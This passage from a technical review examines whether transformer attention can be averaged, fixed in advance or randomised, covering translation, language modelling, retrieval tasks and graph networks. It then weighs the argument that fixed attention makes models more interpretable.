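All of these methods become harder to use if the head is the wrong unit to study. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether single features travel through several heads at once, and reported preliminary results in *Progress on Attention*. They trained 100,000 features to reproduce one layer of an 18-layer model, moving each feature between positions with its own mixture of the layer's frozen attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

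The spreading also appeared to cross layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it used about half as many active features as two separate sets with the same error. This evidence is indirect, because a joint set would also use fewer active features if heads in the two layers duplicated each other's work.

Luger and colleagues were more cautious a year later. They still suspected that some features are spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They did find the reverse, a single head with three apparently unrelated jobs. It links the two parts of a year, links the pieces of long words, and connects each line break to the one before. One effect can also involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that more than forty heads in GPT-2 were needed to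 account for 80% of the attention effects in one example. After further training made the model's attention sparse, five were enough. Both arrangements make heatmaps harder to interpret, because one map may show several jobs at once or only a fraction of one.

### Replacing attention with its average

Freezing keeps the attention pattern from one text. Replacing the pattern with an average over many texts tests how much a trained model depends on adapting its attention to its input. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) did this with the pretrained transformers of its time, giving them constant attention matrices. Performance on six tasks fell by 8% on average, and replacing only half of the matrices reduced it little or not at all. Better models lost more, which suggested that part of their advantage came from attention that adapts to the input.

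Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used a more refined average in September 2026. For every pair of common tokens, they measured $W_{st}$, the attention that token $s$ gives on average to token $t$ when both are present. For a new text $X$, they rescaled these averages so that they add up to 1:

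$$\hat A_{stX} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

Suppose "was" gives average attention weights of 0.30 to "film", 0.10 to "the" and 0.10 to itself. In the text "the film was", these would be rescaled to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The replacement weights depend on which words are present but not on their order, so they would stay the same if "film" came before "the". Adler and colleagues also replaced what each token passes on with its average, so their substitution removes more than context-dependent attention.

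Averages of this kind describe a model's typical behaviour well. Adler and colleagues used a related average, which ignores the individual text, to predict how the mean vector of each of the 1,000 most common tokens changes from layer to layer. The cosine between predicted and actual vectors, averaged over layers, was 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. Predictions for two Llama models were worse, mainly because of an approximation in the feed-forward step.

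In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing attention with the averages made no difference to the prediction error for roughly the first 100 training steps, although the error was falling fast. After that, the replacement increased the error, and the increase grew sharply around the time when induction heads form. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with averaged attention all three did about equally badly. Much of the benefit of size therefore depended on the context-specific processing that the replacement removes.

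In fully trained models, the damage from holding attention constant depends on the prompt. The table shows how much the next-token prediction error rises. A rise of 2.36 means the model assigns the correct token roughly a tenth of its former probability.

| Prompt | Averaged attention, GPT-2 | Averaged attention, Gemma-2 | Shuffled context, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that repeat | 9.19 | 14.01 | 7.09 |
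| Task shown by five examples | 9.90 | 18.02 | 5.86 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| Random tokens without repeats | −0.82 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Both models fail when the answer has to come from the prompt. The last row is a control, since nothing in the prompt helps to predict the next token. In that row, the substitution is harmless for GPT-2 but harms Gemma-2 almost as much as it does on ordinary text, although Adler and colleagues call it harmless. Some of the damage to Gemma-2 must therefore come from something other than losing useful clues in the prompt.

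To separate where a head attends from what it copies, Adler and colleagues split the difference between a head's actual output $z$ and the average-based prediction $\hat z$ into two sums:

$$z - \hat z = \sum_t (A_t - \hat A_t)\, v_t + \sum_t \hat A_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the actual attention to token $t$, $v_t$ is what the token passes on in this text, and $\mu_t$ is what it passes on average. The first sum is the part of the deviation due to unusual attention, and the second is the part due to unusual content. In GPT-2, unusual attention accounted for about four-fifths of the deviation on the repeated random tokens. But it also accounted for most of the deviation on random tokens without repeats, so unusual attention alone doesn't show that a model is using its context.

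Among GPT-2's 144 heads, three induction heads ranked in the top twenty for deviation from the average, while the previous-token heads that supply them ranked near the bottom. The ranking compares a head's typical output with the prediction, so averaging a low-ranked head may still be harmful in a particular text. The average for a previous-token head spreads its weight over all the words that often come just before the current one, whereas the real head puts its weight on the word that comes before it in the text.

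The losses from averaging also apply only to models that learned to rely on context-dependent attention. A model trained with fixed attention from the start could adapt its other parts to the fixed weights.

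## Models whose attention is fixed in advance, and what they lose

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers with attention fixed at equal weights on all words. Others have since tried fixed attention in transformers, using positional patterns, bell curves, random numbers and Fourier transforms, mostly to save computation.

### Positional patterns in translation

Many attention heads in trained translation models follow a simple pattern, such as attending to the previous word, whatever it is. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) therefore uses seven hand-written patterns to replace seven of the eight heads in every layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence.

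Three of the patterns put all the weight on a single token: the current one, the previous one or the next one. Two cover the more distant context to the left and right, and two cover the whole sentence, favouring its end or its start. These last four spread their weight according to a cubic rule. For the left-hand context of token $i$, counting from zero, the weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3} \quad \text{for } j \le i-2$$

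and zero elsewhere. At the sixth token of any sentence, this head gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64.

The eighth head in each encoder layer and all the attention in the decoder were still learned. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for a model with only one head per encoder layer.

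| Translation | Training sentences | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
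| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

With millions of training sentences, the fixed patterns lowered scores by at most 0.6 points. With 159,000 or fewer, they raised scores by between 1.2 and 3.0 points, probably because the patterns already encode the importance of neighbouring words, which is hard to learn from a small dataset. Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline, since heavily tuned systems from earlier work scored 33.60 on the small German task and 10.37 on the Korean one.

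The last column limits what the experiment can prove. Removing seven of the eight learned heads without replacing them lowered the scores by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so those heads contributed little to begin with. When Raganato and colleagues fixed the eighth head too, making it attend to the last token, the scores hardly changed.

Fixing attention in advance can make a model worse at translating words with several meanings. The German "Bank" can be a bank or a bench, and the word that shows which is meant may be anywhere in the sentence. On one test of such words, a model with learned heads and a single decoder layer preferred the right translation 80.4% of the time. This fell to 79.3% with seven fixed heads and one learned head, and to 76.1% when Raganato and colleagues switched off the learned head. With six decoder layers, the three figures were 83.1%, 83.4% and 81.6%, so the additional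 layers made up for most of the loss.

### Gaussian windows, and attention between two languages

In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) fixed the decoder's self-attention as well. Self-attention is attention among the words of one sentence, while cross-attention lets the decoder draw on the source sentence. In their model, each self-attention head follows a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token:

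$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(j-c_i)^2}{2}\right), \qquad c_i \in \{i-1,\ i,\ i+1\}$$

The token at the centre gets a weight of 0.40, its neighbours 0.24 each and the next two 0.054 each. The weights don't always add up to 1, because You et al. cut the curve off at the edge of the sentence without rescaling it. For a head centred on the first word, they add up to only about 0.70.

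They then fixed cross-attention too. They multiplied the position of each word in the translation by the average ratio of source length to translation length and centred the curves on or next to the result. A last model kept the fixed self-attention, but its only cross-attention was a single learned head in the final decoder layer. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Translation | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
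|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (small) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German to English (small) | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English to Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian to English | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English to German (large) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
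| English to French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

The 30.3 against 30.0 in the first row isn't evidence that fixed self-attention is better, because You and colleagues measured it on the same sentences they had used to choose where to centre the curves. Another arrangement of the curves scored only 27.4. Fixed self-attention did slightly worse on six of the eight tasks, and its largest loss, 1.2 points, was on French, which had the most training data.

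Each word's representation does need information from neighbouring words. When You and colleagues removed self-attention altogether, the Romanian score fell from 33.0 to 27.0, whereas with the bell curves it was 32.9. The feed-forward networks seem to partly make up for the loss of learned attention. In models with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward networks lowered the score by 1.8 points with learned self-attention and 3.2 points with fixed self-attention.

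Fixing cross-attention did much more damage, lowering scores by 4.7 to 10.3 points and roughly halving both Japanese scores. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so a word's position in an English translation is a poor predictor of where its source word appears. The single learned head recovered at least 65% of the loss on the six smaller tasks but only about a third on the two large ones.

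BLEU can also miss errors that matter to a reader. You et al. tested whether the models scored a correct German translation higher than the same translation without "nicht" ("not"). The fully learned model did so 94.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the model with fixed self-attention and 83.2% for the fully fixed model.

### Random and Fourier mixing

Positional patterns and bell curves build in some knowledge of language, because they favour nearby words. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, tried attention that starts with no such knowledge. Each head computes

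$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(R)\,V$$

where $R$ is a matrix of random numbers, with one row and one column for each position. In one version $R$ never changes, which makes it fixed attention. In another, training adjusts $R$, but the finished weights are still the same for every text. The table compares the two with an ordinary transformer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text: a perplexity of 40 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

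| Test | Ordinary transformer | Trained constant weights | Fixed random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (BLEU) | 27.67 | 27.27 | 23.89 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 41.57 | 41.12 | 38.31 |
| Language modelling (perplexity) | 38.21 | 40.60 | 50.52 |

Training the constants recovered more than four-fifths of the loss in each row. So most of the loss on these tests came from using arbitrary constants, and much less came from using the same constants for every text.

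Fixed attention loses much more accuracy when a model has to compare two sentences. With trained constants as attention weights, accuracy on a sentiment task was 91.2%, close to the ordinary model's 92.2%. But on judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 59.2%, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary model. Tay and colleagues explain that the model takes both sentences as one input text, so its self-attention has to match words across them. This weakness didn't show up in their translation results because those models kept learned cross-attention, which Tay and colleagues were mostly unable to replace.

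Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, replaced the self-attention in BERT's design with a Fourier transform, a standard operation that rewrites a sequence as a combination of waves. For a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ it computes

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i nk/N}$$

In a discrete Fourier transform, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the factors depend only on the positions of the input and output and on the length. With four tokens, the factors for $k=1$ are 1, $-i$, $-1$ and $i$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. These factors can be negative or imaginary, and here they add up to zero, so they aren't attention weights in the strict sense. FNet applies the transform along the text and across the components of each vector, then keeps the real part.

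The table shows average scores on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, for models of BERT's smaller size.

| How tokens mix | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Learned attention (BERT) | 83.3 |
| Fourier transform, with two attention layers kept | 80.6 |
| Trained constant matrices | 77.0 |
| Fourier transform | 76.7 |
| Constant random matrices | 56.6 |
| No mixing | 49.3 |

The Fourier model trained 80% faster than BERT on graphics processors. It did about as well as BERT on sentiment (95 to BERT's 93) but worse at judging whether a passage answers a question (80 to BERT's 91). Tay's constant weights similarly fell behind on sentence pairs.

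Constant random matrices scored 20 points below the Fourier transform, though neither adapts to the text. Part of the gap may be a training problem, because random mixing can make the vectors at different positions more alike with each layer, leaving later layers little information to distinguish them.

### Two kinds of randomness: MixiT and Frozen-QK

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, designed a random transformer that avoids this collapse. In their model, MixiT, each position mostly keeps its own vector and adds random amounts of the others:

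$$y_i = W_V\Big(x_i + \sum_j r_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad \sum_j r_{ij} = 0$$

Training leaves the random numbers $r_{ij}$ fixed but updates the value matrix $W_V$ and the rest of the network. MixiT learned to add ten-digit numbers perfectly with 2, 8 or 16 layers. A transformer in which only the first and last steps were trainable reached 100% accuracy with 2 layers but 23% with 16.

Their second model, Frozen-QK, leaves only the query and key matrices at their random starting values. Its attention weights still depend on the text, because the network multiplies those matrices by vectors computed from the text. Training can also influence the weights indirectly, because earlier parts of the network can learn to produce vectors whose queries and keys match where that is useful. Frozen-QK's attention therefore isn't fixed, so its successes aren't evidence in favour of fixed attention.

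The table compares both models with a fully trained transformer. Dong and colleagues tuned each model's size and training settings separately for most tasks. The table shows ordinary perplexity, calculated from the log perplexity they report.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
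| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Memorising 262,144 random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Looking up one of up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chains of up to 16 look-ups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Educational web text (perplexity) | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

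MixiT matches or slightly beats the trained transformer on the first five tasks. In most of them, the relevant information is always in the same place. For instance, the units digits of two ten-digit numbers are always in the same positions, so a constant matrix can combine them. For sentiment, a rough tally of the words seems to be enough. More heads helped MixiT with long addition and brackets but made no difference to sentiment on the reviews. They presumably helped because each head adds a different random mixture that later layers can use.

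The models memorised equally well only when they were large enough. With smaller networks, the fully trained transformer learned every pair, while Frozen-QK learned 69% and MixiT 67%. With the feed-forward networks frozen instead, the model learned only 19%, so those networks matter most for storing facts. The fully trained transformer stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.18 for MixiT. The fully trained transformer's capacity may be higher, since it had already learned every pair.

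Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive on ordinary text. That is fair for the web text, where its perplexity is 12% higher than the trained model's, but on Wikipedia it is 34% higher. MixiT's perplexity is more than two and a half times the trained model's on both, though the gap looks much smaller on the logarithmic scale. These were small models that read 256 tokens at a time, so longer texts, with more to look up, could widen the gap.

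Frozen-QK also trained 24% faster than the ordinary transformer, and MixiT 32% faster. Dong and colleagues proved that one layer of Frozen-QK followed by a feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The theorem doesn't bound the number of heads needed or guarantee that training will find the solution, so the look-up results are better evidence of what Frozen-QK can do in practice.

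### Why a constant matrix can't look things up

MixiT's two worst accuracy scores come from tasks in which the model must find an earlier copy of a word and give what followed it. Induction heads do this in ordinary transformers. For example, a text might pair letters with digits and then repeat one of the letters, and the model has to give the digit that followed that letter the first time.

| Text | Answer | Position of the answer |
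|---|---|---|
| A 4 B 7 C 2 A | 4 | 2 |
| A 4 B 7 C 2 B | 7 | 4 |
| A 4 B 7 C 2 C | 2 | 6 |

Learned attention can put its weight on position 2, 4 or 6, depending on the last letter. A constant matrix gives the last position the same weights $w_1, \dots, w_7$ in all three texts, so attention produces

$$\sum_{j=1}^{7} w_j v_j$$

The first six terms are identical in all three texts. Only $v_7$ differs. It comes from the final letter, which by itself doesn't indicate the digit because the pairings are random. If the weights favour position 4, the model answers 7 every time and is right for one of the three texts. Equal weights on the three digits produce a three-way tie.

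Dong and colleagues' retrieval task is a longer version of this one, with 1 to 30 pairs. A model that ignored the repeated symbol and picked one of the values in the text at random would be right $1/m$ of the time with $m$ pairs, or 13.3% of the time averaged over all lengths from 1 to 30. MixiT scored 11.2%, so it appears to have made almost no use of the repeated symbol.

Chained look-ups repeat the step. In "adcada", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which is followed by "d". That "d" leads back to the earlier "d", which is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". Each step depends on what the previous one found, and no fixed position is right for every text.

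Dong and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which is that a constant matrix makes the output of attention a linear function of its input, and looking something up is not linear. The feed-forward networks after the attention step aren't linear, so if constant attention delivered a separable copy of every token to the last position, a large enough feed-forward network could work out the answer there. But it would have to handle every letter in every possible place, and the number of combinations grows with the length of the text. Learned attention can compare the last letter with every earlier one using the same small set of parameters.

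The same limitation probably explains much of what happened in the other experiments. A model has to choose positions based on the content to find the next source word to translate or to match words across two sentences, but not to mix a word with its neighbours.

### Keeping some learned attention

Language models seem to need some layers of content-dependent attention, but fewer than they usually have. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters in which some or all layers used the same attention map for every input. The model produced these maps by processing a fixed sequence of random vectors or ordinary text. Training shaped the maps, so they resemble Tay's trained constants more than attention fixed in advance.

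LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Attention | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in every layer | 22.9% | 38.1 |
| Constant in every layer, from random vectors | 1.3% | 84.8 |
| Constant in every layer, from a fixed text | 1.4% | 79.1 |
| Alternating with ordinary layers, from random vectors | 22.0% | 39.3 |
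| Alternating with ordinary layers, from a fixed text | 20.3% | 38.5 |

Models with constant attention maps in every layer lost almost all ability to predict the last word of a passage, which the LAMBADA test measures. Their average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests fell only from 51.9% to 48.0% or 50.0%, but guessing would have scored 39.9%, so these tests could show only a small difference. Using ordinary attention in every second layer restored nearly all the lost performance. When Xue and colleagues kept ordinary attention only in the first or last layer of a model with random-vector maps, LAMBADA accuracy dropped to zero.

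*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), by Li, Tai and colleagues, makes the choice head by head. They trained a language model normally until halfway, found the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least from text to text, and replaced each one's weights with an approximation of their average. The replacement needs only two lists of numbers, $a$ for positions and $r$ for distances:

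$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_j + r_{i-j})}{\sum_{k \le i}\exp(a_k + r_{i-k})}$$

For example, a large $a_1$ reproduces an attention sink at the first token, and a large $r_1$ reproduces a head that attends to the previous token.

Replacing a quarter of the heads this way had raised perplexity by the end of training by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Replacing half the heads raised it by 2.5% and 2.0%. When the quarter was chosen at random, the increase was nearly twice as large. Timing mattered even more. In the smaller model, replacing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, but replacing them at the end raised it by 8.2%. Much of the damage from replacing attention in a finished model therefore occurs because the other parts can't adapt to the change.

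Partly fixed models can still retrieve information from a text. Li and colleagues trained several models to recall values from eight pairs and then tested them on 64. A model with some fixed heads got 54.4% right, compared with 26 to 29% for an ordinary model and for models with heads removed. Fixed heads may have helped the learned ones specialise, but models with heads removed did better on longer texts with the same number of pairs. Replacing a quarter of the heads with fixed ones made each later training step only about 6% faster.

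### Fixed and learned weights in graph networks

Graph networks face the same choice outside language. They classify items that are linked to one another, such as research papers that cite each other, and each layer gives an item a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours'. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, set the weights by a formula:

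$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of links item $i$ has, counting one to itself. A paper with four links gives a weight of 0.25 to a neighbour that also has four and 0.05 to a neighbour with a hundred, whatever the papers are about. The weights depend on the shape of the graph and don't have to add up to 1.

In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković and colleagues (2017) instead learned the weights from the items' contents. This raised accuracy from 81.4% to 83.0% on one citation network and from 70.9% to 72.5% on another, while on a third both methods scored 79.0%. In a more controlled comparison on networks of interacting proteins, the same model scored an F1 of 0.973 with learned weights and 0.934 with equal ones. Fixed weights probably lose so little here because the links already select the relevant items, so the weights only divide the influence among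 a few neighbours.

Learning the weights doesn't guarantee the ability to look things up either. The score in Veličković's model is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j\big)$$

where $W$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are trained and LeakyReLU is a function that always rises with its input. For a given item $i$ the first term is the same for every neighbour, so only the second affects their order. Two items with the same neighbours must therefore rank them identically, even if they need different ones. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) pointed this out in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?* and removed the restriction by applying LeakyReLU before the multiplication by the trained vector.

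## The argument that fixed attention is more transparent

Raganato and colleagues fixed attention in advance to avoid learning patterns they considered trivial, and You and colleagues did so to find out how much translation depends on the flexibility of learned attention. Like most researchers who fixed attention, they were not trying to make models easier to understand. One could still argue that their designs are more transparent. If anyone can look up the weights, the model should be easier to understand than one that computes new weights for every text.

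Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, come closest to stating this claim. They examined the attention maps of two BERT-based models, one that picks sentences for a summary and one that divides a text into topics. They turned the patterns they recognised into rules, such as attending to the previous token or to other occurrences of the same word, and built the rules into attention heads. This improved accuracy and efficiency, and they argue that it also improved interpretability, because the weights now encode relationships that a person can name. However, some of their rules depend on the text, and they say only that the patterns give insight into "a subset of parameters in the model".

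*AILA* (2025) describes language models with an adjustable setting for how strictly attention keeps to groups of related meanings. It claims a similar benefit, that designers can set interpretability in the architecture instead of analysts looking for it after training. Neither paper sets out the full argument for fixed weights, so one has to reconstruct it from remarks like these and from the designs.

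### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can read the weights before the model runs, because they don't depend on the content of the text.
2. No trained scoring network produces the weights, so nobody has to explain why the model attended where it did.
3. An auditor can check the weights against the rule that the designers wrote down, and can edit them directly.
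4. Given the weights, attention is a linear sum, so one can calculate exactly what each position contributes to it.

The conclusion is that a model with fixed attention is more transparent than one with learned attention. The premises are only about the attention layer, so the argument also assumes that making one part of a model more transparent makes the whole model easier to understand.

This argument resembles Rudin's (2018) case for inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, the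 rules did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. A judge can apply the rules by hand and see which facts they don't use.

A transformer with fixed attention doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can work out its prediction from its attention weights. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with a lightly constrained form, and fixed attention belongs near the lightly constrained end. Rudin also uses an example to show that a map of which parts of an image a network uses doesn't explain its prediction. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

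Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and they make the gap more precise. Researchers still sort models by these senses. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees so that a person can follow a whole tree.

Fixed attention helps with decomposability, since "attend to the previous token" is an intuitive description of one part of the model. It does little for simulatability, the ability to grasp the whole model at once. Fixing self-attention removes only the query and key matrices, which contain about 0.5 million of the 3.1 million weights in an encoder layer of the larger models that You and colleagues trained. It also doesn't make the training algorithm easier to understand, because the same methods still train the rest of the network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*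 argues that any claim about interpretability should specify one definition, and the argument for fixed attention is sound only if that definition is decomposability.

### What each premise establishes

The first premise is true, but a reader can see the weights without understanding them. A bell curve centred on the previous token can be described in one line, but a random matrix for texts of 512 tokens has 262,144 entries per head, and a reader would learn almost nothing from seeing them all printed. Learned weights can also be inspected once the model has run, which is why Wiegreffe and Pinter called them a vehicle of partial transparency. Fixed weights have the advantage of being known in advance for every text.

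The second premise describes a larger reduction in work, because explaining a hand-written head requires none of the sorting through pairs of features that Kamath and colleagues did to explain a learned attention score. But the premise doesn't cover every model whose weights are the same for all texts. When training sets the constants, as in some of Tay's models, one can read the numbers without knowing why training arrived at them. Even when people write the weights by hand, their reason for choosing them may be shallow. For example, You and colleagues chose where to centre their bell curves by translation score.

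The third premise is right about checking but less helpful about editing. Raganato and colleagues switched off the heads of their English-to-German model one at a time. Switching off the fixed head for the current token raised the BLEU score by 0.12, while switching off the one for the previous token lowered it by 3.05. Both patterns are fully known, but we can't tell from them how much the translation depends on each head. The current-token head was probably dispensable because the residual connection already carries each token's own vector forward. Someone who edits fixed weights knows exactly how the weighted sum will change, but still has to run the model to see how the translation changes.

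The fourth premise also holds for a frozen attention pattern, but fixed attention has an advantage when the text changes. In the "Mrs Okafor" example, the frozen analysis gave the first "Mrs" no credit because it left out that word's effect on the attention weights. In a model with fixed attention, replacing one word with another can't change the weights, so the linear calculation remains correct for the new text. This advantage applies to one attention layer and not to the layers around it.

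### Why constant weights can't explain a difference

People often want an explanation because two cases came out differently. They may ask why the model called one review negative and a similar one positive. Weights that are the same for both reviews can't explain the difference.

With equal weights on "the film awful", the sentiment score is (0.05 + 0.20 − 3.00)/3, or −0.92. If we replace "awful" with "superb" and its push is +3.00, the score becomes (0.05 + 0.20 + 3.00)/3, or +1.08. The verdict changes from negative to positive, although every weight is still one third. The whole difference comes from the hidden state at the last position and the output layer that turns it into a push.

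One can write the general case as a sum of two parts. Let $\alpha_t$ and $h_t$ be the weights and hidden states for one text, and $\alpha'_t$ and $h'_t$ those for another of the same length. The difference between their scores is

$$S - S' = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \alpha'_t)\,\theta \cdot h'_t \;+\; \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta \cdot (h_t - h'_t)$$

The first sum is the effect of the change in attention, and the second is the effect of the change in content. With fixed attention, the first sum is always zero. Suppose instead that a model with learned attention gives "the film awful" its original weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and gives "the film superb" weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The scores are −0.545 and +1.245, a difference of 1.79. The change in content accounts for +2.40 of that difference, and the change in attention for −0.61.

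A defender can fairly count this as progress, because it eliminates one of two possible sources of the difference, but the remaining source was already the harder one to read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, argues that an attention pattern is already legible because one can plot it, and that the opaque half of a head is what it copies. This somewhat overstates how legible attention patterns are, since a plot doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Still, fixing attention doesn't change the legibility of what the head copies, which is the half Oskin considers opaque.

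Oskin also describes a failed design in which a head's output was easy to read but carried no information about the input. He tied the output to the model's vocabulary so that it would decode directly into words, but the head learned to produce the same output for every text, reflecting how common each word is.

Fixed weights can explain a few differences in a model's output. If the weights depend on position, moving "awful" can change its share of the sum. With equal weights, adding four neutral words to a three-word review lowers the share of "awful" from one third to one seventh, which may explain why the longer review gets a milder score. But these explanations only involve the arrangement or length of a text, and people more often ask about its words.

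The argument holds almost completely for one kind of model, which processes each word separately and then gives all words equal weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a network of this kind. Each word has the same score wherever it occurs, so one could print the entire model as a dictionary of word scores and check any prediction by looking up the words and averaging their scores. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, say more generally that a model whose coefficients are the same for all inputs typically reduces to an ordinary linear model.

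The dictionary-like network classified film reviews nearly as well as the full LSTM with learned attention, but it was far worse at recognising diabetes. Its transparency depends on keeping the words separate. If an LSTM processes the text first, the contribution at "awful" depends on the neighbouring words, so it can't be looked up in a dictionary of fixed word scores, even though every attention weight is still one third.

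### Whether the opaque work disappears or moves

If a network consisted only of attention layers with fixed weights, stacking them would do no harm. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the weight matrices of two layers, $X$ the input vectors, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ the matrices that transform the vectors. The two layers then reduce to one:

$$A_2\,(A_1 X W_1)\,W_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,X\,(W_1 W_2)$$

Real models put a nonlinear function $\varphi$ between the layers, usually in a feed-forward network. The result is $A_2\,\varphi(A_1 X W_1)\,W_2$, which doesn't simplify in this way. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are still known exactly, but a word's contribution now depends on which other words are present.

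A small invented model makes this visible. It reads two words and gives each a weight of 0.5. One component, $n$, is the average of a feature that is 1 for "bad" and 0 for other words. The other, $g$, does the same for "not". A feed-forward layer then computes

$$\text{score} = -2n + 4\max(0,\; n + g - 0.5)$$

| Text | Weights | $n$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film bad | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
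| not bad | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| film film | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not film | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Replacing the first "film" with "not" raises the score by 2 if the next word is "bad" and has no effect if the next word is "film". The attention map is the same in all four rows. Understanding what "not" does requires reading the feed-forward layer. That is easy when the layer has one nonlinear unit, but each feed-forward network in the larger models of You and colleagues has 2,048 units.

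In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that the computation for a task can move out of attention in this way. They studied strings of nested brackets, where a model has to track which brackets are still open. After "([]", for instance, the only bracket that can close is the round one. The obvious solution is an attention head that points to the last unmatched opening bracket, and a map of that head's attention would be easy to interpret.

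The proof shows that a two-layer transformer can also predict perfectly while its second layer attends equally to everything. The first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth. When the second layer sums the vectors, those for "[" and "]" cancel, which leaves the information about "(". A six-layer feed-forward network then turns the sum into a prediction. The second layer's equal weights are as transparent as weights can be, but they don't show which brackets match.

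This result shows only what is possible, and only for an artificial language. But Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models on the task and found that accurate ones typically did not develop the easily interpreted pattern.

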